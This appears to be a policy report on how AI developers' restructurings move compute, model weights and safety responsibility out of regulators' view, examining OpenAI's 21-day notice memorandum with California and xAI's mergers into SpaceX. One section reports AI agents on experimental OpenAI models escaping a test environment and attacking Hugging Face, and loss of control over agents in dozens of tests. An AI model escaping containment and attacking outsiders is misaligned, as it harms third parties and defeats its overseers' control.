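# Notifying regulators when AI developers restructure: transfers of compute, model weights and safety responsibilities

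## What a restructuring can move, and why a regulator may not see it

An AI developer restructures when it changes which legal entity owns, controls or carries out all or part of its business. It may merge with another firm, split off a subsidiary, license its technology or move abroad. Compute, model weights and safety responsibility can all change hands in a restructuring, and all three matter to public safety. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Safety responsibility is the authority and duty to assess a model's risks, require safeguards and stop a release. Few laws specifically require developers to report these transfers. Authorities that learn of them mostly do so through rules on other matters, such as mergers, taxes, exports or nuclear plants.

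Part of the difficulty is that legal duties fall on legal entities, which are people and organisations, such as corporations, that can own property, sign contracts and answer in court. California's AI safety statute, in the copy that Counsel Stack publishes, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". But what the public calls an AI developer is usually a group of entities under one name. In SpaceX's *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026), for example, "we" means the rocket company Space Exploration Technologies Corp. and its consolidated subsidiaries. A duty that binds one company in such a group does not automatically bind the others. However, a statute can cover more of the group by counting affiliates (companies that control one another or share a controller), as California's does when it measures revenue.

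### The operations

Take an invented group of three companies:

```
Parent
 ├── Model Company: holds the weights, sells a chatbot,
 │                  employs the safety team
 └── Chip Company:  owns the chips, rents them to Model Company
```

Each row below starts again from that arrangement.

| Operation | Compute | Weights | Safety responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intragroup transfer: Model Company assigns the weights to New Company, another subsidiary of Parent | Chip Company | New Company | The team still works for Model Company, which no longer owns the model |
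| Licence: Model Company lets an outside firm run a copy of the weights | Chip Company; the outside firm uses its own chips | Model Company owns them; both firms have a copy | The team covers Model Company's product; the contract settles who covers the other firm's |
| Sale and leaseback: Chip Company sells the chips to an investor and rents them back | The investor owns the chips; Chip Company controls their daily use | Model Company | The team, as before |
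| Spin-off: Parent hands its shares in Chip Company to Parent's own shareholders | Chip Company, now outside the group | Model Company | The team, as before |
| Merger: a buyer acquires Parent | Chip Company, under the buyer | Model Company, under the buyer | The team, under managers whom the buyer can replace |
| Relocation: Parent moves Model Company's business into a new company abroad | Chip Company, in the old country | The foreign company | The foreign company; the team may stay behind |

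In every row the chatbot can keep its name, its web address and its answers. A user would notice nothing.

An intragroup transfer is the hardest to spot from outside because both companies have the same ultimate owner, so there is no outside buyer and often no announcement. Such a transfer can move people as well as assets. Suppose Parent takes over the safety team's employment contracts and Model Company then buys the team's assessments as a service. Model Company may keep the legal duty to manage risk, while the people able to carry it out work for Parent. Whether they can still stop a release depends on a services contract that no outsider has read.

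A developer can license model weights without transferring ownership. Because weights can be copied, the licensee gains the practical power to run the model while the licensor keeps its own copy. In a sale and leaseback, ownership of the chips changes but the machines stay where they are. It may be unclear even from the accounts who owns what. SpaceX treated some of its leases of AI infrastructure as "failed" sale-leasebacks and recorded billions of dollars of obligations as debt, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*.

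A merger usually brings a change of control, meaning that a different person or body can direct the company afterwards. The deal can involve more legal entities than the buyer and the company being bought. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), by which it acquired the AI developer xAI, has four parties: SpaceX, xAI's holding company, and two SpaceX subsidiaries called K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. To determine which entity owes a duty after such a deal, one has to know which of the parties survived it.

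Regulators look mostly at the product, which a restructuring can leave unchanged. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that frontier AI rules focus on systems offered to outside users, where deployment is more visible. The paper is about models that companies use only in-house, but the observation also applies to a change of owner behind an unchanged product. Proposals to give regulators more information have had a similar focus. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recommended registration and reporting requirements that would give regulators information about development processes, models and applications. A regulator could receive all of that and still not know which company owned the weights. It also can't be expected to work this out unaided, because regulators are likely to have limited expertise and access to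 information, as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes in its advice.

### Ordinary reasons for restructuring

A developer may carry out any of these operations without wishing to escape supervision. A lender that pays for chips often prefers to have them held by a special-purpose company, which owns little else and carries the related debt, so that the developer's other creditors cannot easily claim them if the developer fails. Tax advisers care which country the income from licensed technology arises in. Creditors can generally claim only the assets of the company that owes them money, which gives a group reason to put a risky line of business into a separate subsidiary.

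A stock market listing is another familiar commercial motive for restructuring. Investors buy shares in one company, so the owners gather into it whatever they want to sell. Elon Musk announced on 2 February 2026 that SpaceX had acquired xAI, as Berg (2026) reported in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*. The stated aim was to launch data centres into space, and SpaceX was already planning a listing that would value it at more than $1 trillion. Four months later, SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or about $75 billion. The merger agreement is dated 31 January, so an authority that relied on the news would have learned of the deal two days later.

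A supervisor would sometimes want a company to restructure. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, consider large technology companies that offer payments and other financial services. They suggest that such companies may need to place their financial business in designated legal entities under a holding company, so that financial rules apply only to that business. A developer that gathered its most advanced AI work into one subsidiary might make an AI regulator's job easier in the same way.

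Motive is therefore a poor basis for a duty to notify. A transfer of weights recommended by a tax adviser and one meant to avoid a safety statute can produce identical paperwork and leave the weights in the same place, so an authority needs to know about both.

### Regulating the company, and finding its edge

Early AI rules mostly targeted individual models. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what is measurable.

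Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead, partly because training compute is a poor measure of capability and is hard to count. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. It is also unclear whether the total should include compute spent on generating training data, or on a training run that failed and had to restart. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that developers already adjust their models' weights almost weekly, which makes it hard to say when a new model exists.

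The more important argument for restructurings is that some dangers do not belong to any model. They arise when a developer guards an algorithmic secret badly, fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's words, "secretly or opaquely abolishes a core internal governance mechanism". The last is a loss of safety responsibility, and a rule about the properties of models would not cover it. Their sample statute would instead apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one.

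Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend basing regulation on the corporate entity partly because it is older and more stable than the model, but lawyers can still redraw it. A group that spends $1.8 billion a year could divide the work between two subsidiaries at $900 million each, and neither would reach the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection and answer that the law already has remedies. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners answerable for a company's obligations, bankruptcy judges can pool the assets of related companies, and labour and banking law have tests for treating companies under common control as one. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion in bad faith would be obvious.

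This argument is fairly convincing for spending thresholds, but it is less helpful for ensuring that regulators are notified. Each of those remedies requires someone to know already that the separate companies exist and what each of them holds. Veil piercing also generally requires some abuse of the corporate form, which an honest refinancing does not involve. The small number of developers does not help much either, because each may have a great many subsidiaries. Although dividing a research budget leaves traces in the accounts, transferring a file between two sister companies may leave none that an outsider can see.

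A broader definition of the developer closes part of the gap. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a developer as one that can include several legal entities in formal partnership, expressly so that collaborators cannot stay under a threshold by splitting a model's development. This definition only covers entities that have an agreement with each other. If one firm published a half-trained model and another finished it with no agreement between them, they would count as two developers.

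Financial regulators have dealt with this for decades. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, Goodhart (2008) explained that effective regulation puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside its boundary, so business moves out. Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, distinguish two porous borders, one between regulated and less regulated entities and one between states. A company can cross the first through a spin-off and the second by relocating. According to a recent CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, the reforms after the 2008 crisis made banks safer, and in many cases risk moved to markets that bank supervisors see less well.

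Regulating an activity instead of a type of entity does not solve the problem, as the IMF's *Effective Shadow Banking Regulation Must Cover Activities and Entities* (2014) shows. If a rule covers only one type of entity, it misses an activity that moves to another type. Covering only one activity catches that move, but misses a firm that switches to a different activity with much the same economic result. Borio and colleagues conclude that neither approach can be assumed in advance to be best and that the two can reinforce each other.

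When a developer restructures, the case for basing thresholds on the model is stronger than its critics allow. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. One of their criteria is resilience to circumvention, and they judge training compute difficult to game. Reassigning weights to a new subsidiary, which a group can do in an afternoon, does not undo the training that produced them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, likewise wants the law to define frontier models by capability, which does not change when a model's owner does.

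Even so, a rule triggered by a model has to bind a person or company, and the verb in the rule's definition helps determine which one. California's definition depends on who trained the model. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body whose members would include any entity "maintaining" a model above 10^26 operations, which describes a company that merely received the weights much better. It also proposes letting the supervisor designate firms case by case where they are "plainly structured to evade the rules". For export controls, the Atlantic Council recommends that policymakers regulate the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors as a unit. All of these schemes still require someone to find out who holds what.

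### Notice, consent and exchange

Governments have four basic ways to find out. Each needs a trigger, the event that sets the duty running.

Under prior notice, a company must tell the authority a set time before it acts, but does not need permission. The nearest example in AI is OpenAI's agreement with California, which requires 21 days' notice. Under after-the-fact notice, the company must report within a set time after acting. Under prior consent, it may not go ahead with the transaction until the authority approves it, as with transfers of US nuclear plant licences. Under information exchange, one authority passes the information it receives in notifications to another, automatically or on request. EU tax authorities do this with cross-border tax arrangements.

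An authority can do more if it learns of a restructuring before it happens. Suppose Parent, in the invented group above, decides to move Model Company's business abroad. If the authority hears a month ahead, it can ask who will employ the safety team and whether the foreign company will take over Model Company's promises. It can secure records while the people who keep them are within reach of its own courts, and warn its counterpart abroad. If a statute gives it grounds, it can seek conditions or an order that stops the transfer. If it hears a month afterwards, it can ask the same questions, but of a company in another country, and it can perhaps impose a fine or demand that Parent reverse the move.

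Some transfers are harder to reverse than others. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and an owner can hand them back. A dispersed safety team is harder to reassemble, though a company can rehire people. Transfers of weights are the hardest to reverse, because returning a copy does not prove that no other copy remains. Weights are also the easiest of the three to move, so a delay in learning of a transfer harms a regulator most when it involves weights.

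Earlier notice is not always better for everyone. Prior notice only gives the authority more time, which is of little use if it has no power to act. Prior consent adds that power, but it delays transactions that are mostly harmless. It also requires officials who can judge a proposal on its merits, which is a problem if Schuett and colleagues are right about regulators' limited expertise. After-the-fact notice burdens companies least and may be enough to keep a register of owners up to date. Information exchange can pass on only what somebody has already reported.

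What triggers a report may matter as much as when it is due. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report at regular intervals and, between reports, disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. Transferring finished weights to a sister company adds no capability, and the managers involved could sincerely believe that it adds no risk. They would then have no reason to report it unless the rule listed weight transfers as a trigger.

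## OpenAI's recapitalisation and the 21-day notice to California

Since October 2025, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had to give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes, including a change of control. The requirement applies only to OpenAI and comes from an agreement that the attorney general could negotiate only because OpenAI began as a charity.

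### Charity law and the abandoned first plan

OpenAI, Inc. began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it launched a commercial subsidiary, which it continued to control, to fund that work. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert the nonprofit into a for-profit company. The department's account gives no indication that OpenAI had told her first.

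Delaware and California both had authority over the recapitalisation through charity law. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives its attorney general, Rob Bonta, primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. His responsibility extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025 that the plan of OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, "is subject to review".

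By then OpenAI had given up its first plan, announced in December 2024. Under that plan a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, would have run the whole business, while the nonprofit would have held a minority of the shares and taken up charitable work in health care, education and science. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that the nonprofit would stay in control, and that its board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and engaging with both attorneys general. Jennings's department calls this engagement "prompting".

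The remaining plan was a recapitalisation, which turned OpenAI's for-profit limited liability company into a public benefit corporation, now OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the ordinary shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025, and the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October. Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that his office had investigated both plans over a year and a half and had secured concessions through "extensive negotiations".

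### Why the power needs a charity

The attorneys general could extract concessions because OpenAI wanted them not to object. A developer owned entirely by ordinary shareholders has no charitable assets for them to protect, so it has no reason to sign an agreement with them. Becoming a public benefit corporation does not change this, because attorneys general are the primary regulators of nonprofits and not of public benefit corporations, as lawyers and advocates critical of the deal point out in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The hypothetical Parent in the previous section could carry out all six operations in that section's table without a charity regulator having any say.

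Under OpenAI's first plan, the nonprofit would have kept no control of the company. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could then no longer have used their power over charities to oversee the business, and that only shareholders could have acted if it grossly disregarded the mission. This could still happen, because paragraph 2 of the memorandum allows the Foundation's board to give up the Class N shares. Doing so would very probably be a change of control and so require 21 days' notice. But California would receive few further notices, since the Foundation would have little left to consent to.

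### What the memorandum requires

The list is in paragraph 19 of the memorandum between OpenAI, Inc. and the California Attorney General (2025). The Foundation must give at least 21 days' prior written notice before consenting to:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- any change to OpenAI Group's mission as set out in its Delaware charter;
- a charter amendment that would remove the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially reduce the rights of the Class N shares;
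- the relocation of either organisation's headquarters outside California.

The deadline depends on the Foundation's consent rather than the deal's completion, which favours the attorney general. Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it enters into a definitive agreement for a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in company financing usually covers mergers and sales of most of a business. The attorney general should therefore hear of a merger that changes control three weeks before OpenAI Group signs the agreement.

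Tying the duty to consent creates a problem for headquarters moves, though. Paragraph 7 lists six actions that need the Foundation's approval, and relocation is not one of them. If OpenAI Group's board could move its headquarters without asking the Foundation, there would be no consent for the notice to precede. The drafting allows this reading, though a judge might well reject it as too literal. OpenAI does promise in paragraph 1 to keep both headquarters in California, but subject to its directors' duties and the Foundation's freedom to advance the mission.

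The memorandum also does not define a change of control. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Over several years, shareholders could remove directors they found too cautious, and the Foundation might start choosing replacements the shareholders would tolerate. This would shift power towards shareholders without any single transaction that required notice.

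Paragraph 20 requires the notice to contain all the material facts the attorney general needs to evaluate it, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. A notice that arrives at six o'clock on a Friday evening counts from the next business day. The attorney general can demand further information and hire outside experts, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. Jennings's review of the recapitalisation took over a year and involved independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Three weeks is very little time for comparable work, so the power to treat an incomplete notice as unfiled may be the attorney general's best means of getting more time.

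The memorandum requires prior notice to the attorney general but does not require his consent. Paragraph 20 mentions the cost of "making the determination", but no clause lets him forbid a transaction. If he objected to one, he could press the Foundation to refuse it. He could also sue in San Francisco Superior Court, which the parties chose for disputes under the memorandum, or rely on his general powers over charities, which he expressly reserved.

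#### The Safety and Security Committee

Changes in safety responsibility come under different clauses, with looser timing, that concern the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to its full board, and chief executive Sam Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024). Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee moved from giving advice to holding a veto in less than eighteen months, and a board could presumably reverse that change just as quickly.

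Paragraph 11 requires the Foundation to give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not set a number of days, so a letter sent the evening before would satisfy the wording. The provisions on completeness and experts in paragraph 20 refer to notices under paragraph 19, so they may not apply to notices under paragraph 11.

The committee sits in the Foundation, but OpenAI Group builds the models, so paragraph 9 requires the two organisations to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The attorney general must receive the contract and any material amendment to it "promptly", which means after the fact. An amendment that narrowed the approval right could therefore be in force before he received it, unless it also counted as a change to the committee's authority under paragraph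 11. It should count, because the committee's power over OpenAI Group depends on the contract, but the memorandum does not connect the two clauses.

Regular meetings might reveal what these clauses do not cover. Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter. OpenAI must also supply "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". A transfer of weights is surely part of its operations, but it will come up at a quarterly meeting only if OpenAI mentions it or the attorney general's staff know to ask, and by then it may be three months old.

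#### Delaware's term

The announcement from Jennings's department describes her own right as "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance", again without giving a number of days. According to the compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026), paragraph 17 of the Statement of No Objection gives Delaware the same 21 days' notice of the same events, except for a move of headquarters out of California. If that is right, the announcement's wording is broader than the list of events that require notice. A reorganisation of the safety staff, for example, is arguably a significant change in governance, but it is not on the list.

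### Moves outside the four events

The table below applies the memorandum's wording to some of the transfers described in the previous section. The entries are interpretations, and OpenAI or the attorney general might read the wording differently.

| OpenAI Group... | Foundation's approval (paragraph 7) | 21 days' notice (paragraph 19) |
|---|---|---|
| sells much of its compute to an outside investor | Yes, if the assets are material | No, unless control of OpenAI Group also changes |
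| assigns its weights to its own subsidiary | Probably not | No |
| licenses its weights to another firm | Probably not, though a permanent exclusive licence might count as a sale | No |
| puts chips into a special-purpose company that it owns | Probably not | No |
| moves its safety staff to another company | No | No |

The sale of assets is the most surprising omission, because paragraph 7 already requires the Foundation's written approval for "any sale of material assets" of OpenAI Group and its subsidiaries, "taken as a whole". The Foundation's directors would therefore know about a sale beforehand, but they need not tell the attorney general. His job is to protect the charity, and a sale at a fair price leaves it no poorer, so the omission is reasonable for ordinary assets such as an office building. It is harder to defend for model weights and compute, because the public also has an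 interest in who buys them.

Even paragraph 7 probably does not cover intragroup transfers, because of the words "taken as a whole". A transfer among OpenAI Group and its subsidiaries does not change what they own in total. The same reasoning applies to a chip company that OpenAI Group sets up and keeps. If it later sold that company, it might need the Foundation's approval, but it would still not have to give California 21 days' notice.

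A licence is harder to classify. Not For Private Gain noted in 2025 that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property no longer excluded AGI technologies, as they once had. The attorneys general were reviewing the whole restructuring at the time. If OpenAI agreed to a similar extension today, with Microsoft or anyone else, it would not be one of the four events that require notice. The Safety and Security Committee might want to examine the agreement, because its remit includes the deployment of models, but that would not oblige anyone to notify the attorney general.

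Something close to the compute case has already happened, although OpenAI was acquiring compute, not disposing of it. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares. These details come from the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published around the agreement's first anniversary. Paragraph 19 did not require notice of the contract. In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate it, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. Bonta may already have known about the contract from his meetings with the company, but the memorandum did not guarantee that he would.

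Paragraph 11 protects the committee's authority but not the safety staff it relies on. The committee's oversight extends to OpenAI Group's "controlled affiliates", so it could still oversee a team that moved to a sister company under the same control, but not one that moved to an outside contractor. Under paragraph 13, OpenAI Group must provide the personnel and services the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. The Foundation could use this to replace lost staff, but the paragraph does not require anyone to tell the attorney general about the loss.

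The first serious test of the list of triggers may be OpenAI's stock market debut. The company filed paperwork in June 2026 and now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. New shares that vote on directors generally need the Foundation's approval, but California is entitled to notice only if the listing changes control, alters the mission or materially reduces the Class N rights. Lawyers can design a listing with those limits in mind. In a letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, campaigners have asked Bonta to examine the Foundation's governance and its adherence to the memorandum, and to have the Foundation's assets valued before any listing.

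### The first year

OpenAI is not known to have given any notice under paragraph 19. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain presumed that the company had complied, because there was no known event that required notice. The memorandum does not require either side to publish a notice or pass it to another authority, so OpenAI could have given one without the public knowing.

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for information had held up models on many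 other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony counts against Weissman's claim, at least on releases. But it comes from the committee's own chair, and Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its power. The contract behind the committee's approval right is not public either.

Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it added two directors to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and government adviser who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation said that he would also join the Safety and Security Committee and attend OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer. It linked the appointment to the commitments made to the two attorneys general. The *OpenAI Report Card*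 calls the appointment the "bare minimum", since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is a fair point about independence, but the overlap has one advantage for notification, because the people who owe California notice will already know what OpenAI Group is planning, having helped to plan it.

The *OpenAI Report Card* also records the dissolution of four safety teams (Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness). Its summary places all four dissolutions after the restructuring, but its fuller account spreads them over roughly two years, so at least some must predate the memorandum. OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team shortly before the cyberattack of July 2026, described below. Under the memorandum, OpenAI could close or merge any of these teams without notice, as long as the committee's formal authority stayed the same. The memorandum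 obliges OpenAI Group to supply what the Foundation reasonably requires, which leaves it to the Foundation to ask. This is weaker than the critics' reading, in which the Foundation must staff the committee properly.

There is little sign that the Foundation has asked for much. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation's committee has the formal power to stop a release, but if Taylor's description is accurate, it relies on employees of the company it supervises for its information. The company in the earlier example that bought its assessments under a services contract was in a similar position.

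Critics also accuse OpenAI of removing the word "safety" from its mission. The *OpenAI Report Card* dates this to the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission afterwards. The two accounts are compatible. Paragraph 19 requires notice of a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's Delaware charter, so OpenAI could reword the mission on its website or in a tax filing without notifying anyone.

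Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which made the first one due by late October 2026. The report had not appeared when Not For Private Gain completed its review in September. Not For Private Gain asked for it to cover the contract on the committee's approval right, the resources the committee receives, and whether the Foundation's powers would continue after a listing.

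### The Hugging Face complaint

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

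The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum, and the complaint's opening pages do not mention it. The choice makes sense because the memorandum contains no penalties. In the lawsuit, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, an injunction and the surrender of profits, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The two laws also apply to developers without a charity in their structure. They let the attorney general act against conduct he has found out about, but they do not require a company to warn him of a restructuring.

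California's complaint names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. The Florida Attorney General notes in a separate lawsuit that the Foundation is the former OpenAI, Inc., so California is suing the same entity that owes it 21 days' notice. Florida named five OpenAI entities, including OpenAI OpCo, LLC and OpenAI Holdings, LLC, as well as Altman, PPC Land reported.

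Much of California's complaint is about what OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI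 out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the attorney general's claims are true, they give little reason to hope that regular meetings will fill the gaps in the list. For a year, OpenAI's senior staff had to be available to him every quarter and keep him informed about operations, yet he says he could not get a full account of the company's safety failures even under subpoena. He knew to ask about them because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were behind it. When a company assigns model weights to a subsidiary, there is no victim to report it, so the attorney general might not know to ask.

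## xAI's mergers and changes of legal form

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has dropped one legal status, merged twice and announced its own dissolution since Elon Musk founded it in 2023. It has no charity above it and no agreement of OpenAI's kind with an attorney general. Outsiders learned of the changes from Musk's posts, the press, Nevada's company register and, eventually, SpaceX's stock market filings.

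| Step | Took effect | How outsiders learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation as a Nevada benefit corporation | 2023 | Press | Less than a year |
| End of benefit-corporation status | May 2024 | Nevada's register, then the press in 2025 | None in the register; more than a year in the press |
| Merger with X | 28 March 2025 | Musk's announcement | Days at most |
| Acquisition by SpaceX | 2 February 2026 | Company statement and Nevada's register; merger agreement in a securities filing | None for the fact; 107 days for the agreement |
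| End of xAI as a separate company | Unconfirmed | Musk's post of 6 May 2026 | Announced in advance |
| Renaming to SpaceXAI | May to July 2026 | Company website and X account | Little or none |
| Renaming to SpaceXSI | Announced by 4 October 2026 | Musk | Announced in advance |

### A status that lapsed unnoticed

xAI began as Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI Group later took. Under Nevada law, an outsider had to assess each year whether xAI was keeping its commitment to a positive effect on society and the environment, and xAI had to publish a report on its public impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. These duties were not specifically about model safety, but they promised the public one regular document about the company's conduct.

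xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* credits the discovery to CNBC, which relied on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. On 5 May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed xAI, along with Anthropic, among the AI companies that had become public benefit corporations. CNBC's report came later that year.

The filing was public, but the news broke more than a year later. An authority could have found the filing by looking up the right company in the right state, though it would have had no particular reason to do so in May 2024. The closest equivalent at OpenAI would be a change to its chartered mission, and OpenAI would have to notify California before making one.

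### Two mergers under one controller

In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owned. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI paid $33 billion in shares and that Musk said at the time that the two companies' futures were "intertwined". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives the effective date as 28 March.

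When X joined the group, the owners seem to have placed a new holding company above the original xAI. This is an inference from the names and dates of three employee share plans that SpaceX took over in the merger agreement of January 2026: xAI Corp. (2023), X Holdings Corp. (2023) and xAI Holdings Corp. (2025). If it is right, SpaceX bought a different company from the one that had been a benefit corporation, although people called both xAI.

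Neither merger was clearly a change of control. SpaceX's prospectus treats both as transactions "between entities under common control", and Musk expected to hold about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after the listing. If xAI had been under a duty like OpenAI's to give notice of a change of control, a regulator could have argued that SpaceX had gained the power to direct xAI, and Musk could have answered that he had directed it both before and after. The wording of OpenAI's memorandum would not settle the argument.

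### How SpaceX acquired xAI

The parties signed the merger agreement on Saturday 31 January 2026 and set the closing for the following Monday. SpaceX had already formed two shell companies in Nevada, and the agreement provided for two mergers in immediate succession:

1. K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into X.AI Holdings Corp. The shell ceased to exist and X.AI Holdings Corp. became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX.
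2. X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. This time the xAI corporation ceased to exist, and the shell survived under the new name X.AI Holdings LLC.

Most xAI shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. The parties intended the two mergers to count as a single reorganisation for US tax purposes, and tax treatment is one of the ordinary motives described earlier.

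xAI therefore stayed a separate subsidiary, but the corporation for which Musk signed the agreement did not survive the deal. Its management changed on paper too. Under the agreement, the officers of the second shell became the officers of X.AI Holdings LLC. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, had signed as the shell's president, so he would have become president of xAI's holding company unless SpaceX appointed someone else.

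#### What the public knew, and when

Outsiders learned of the acquisition on the day it closed. Musk confirmed a Bloomberg report in a signed statement on SpaceX's website, and employees received a memo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX combines with xAI at a $1.25-trillion valuation*. Each merger took effect when the parties filed valid articles of merger with Nevada's secretary of state, so the state received notice at the moment of the change. Public records then listed SpaceX as the "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, as BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO this year* (2026) noted.

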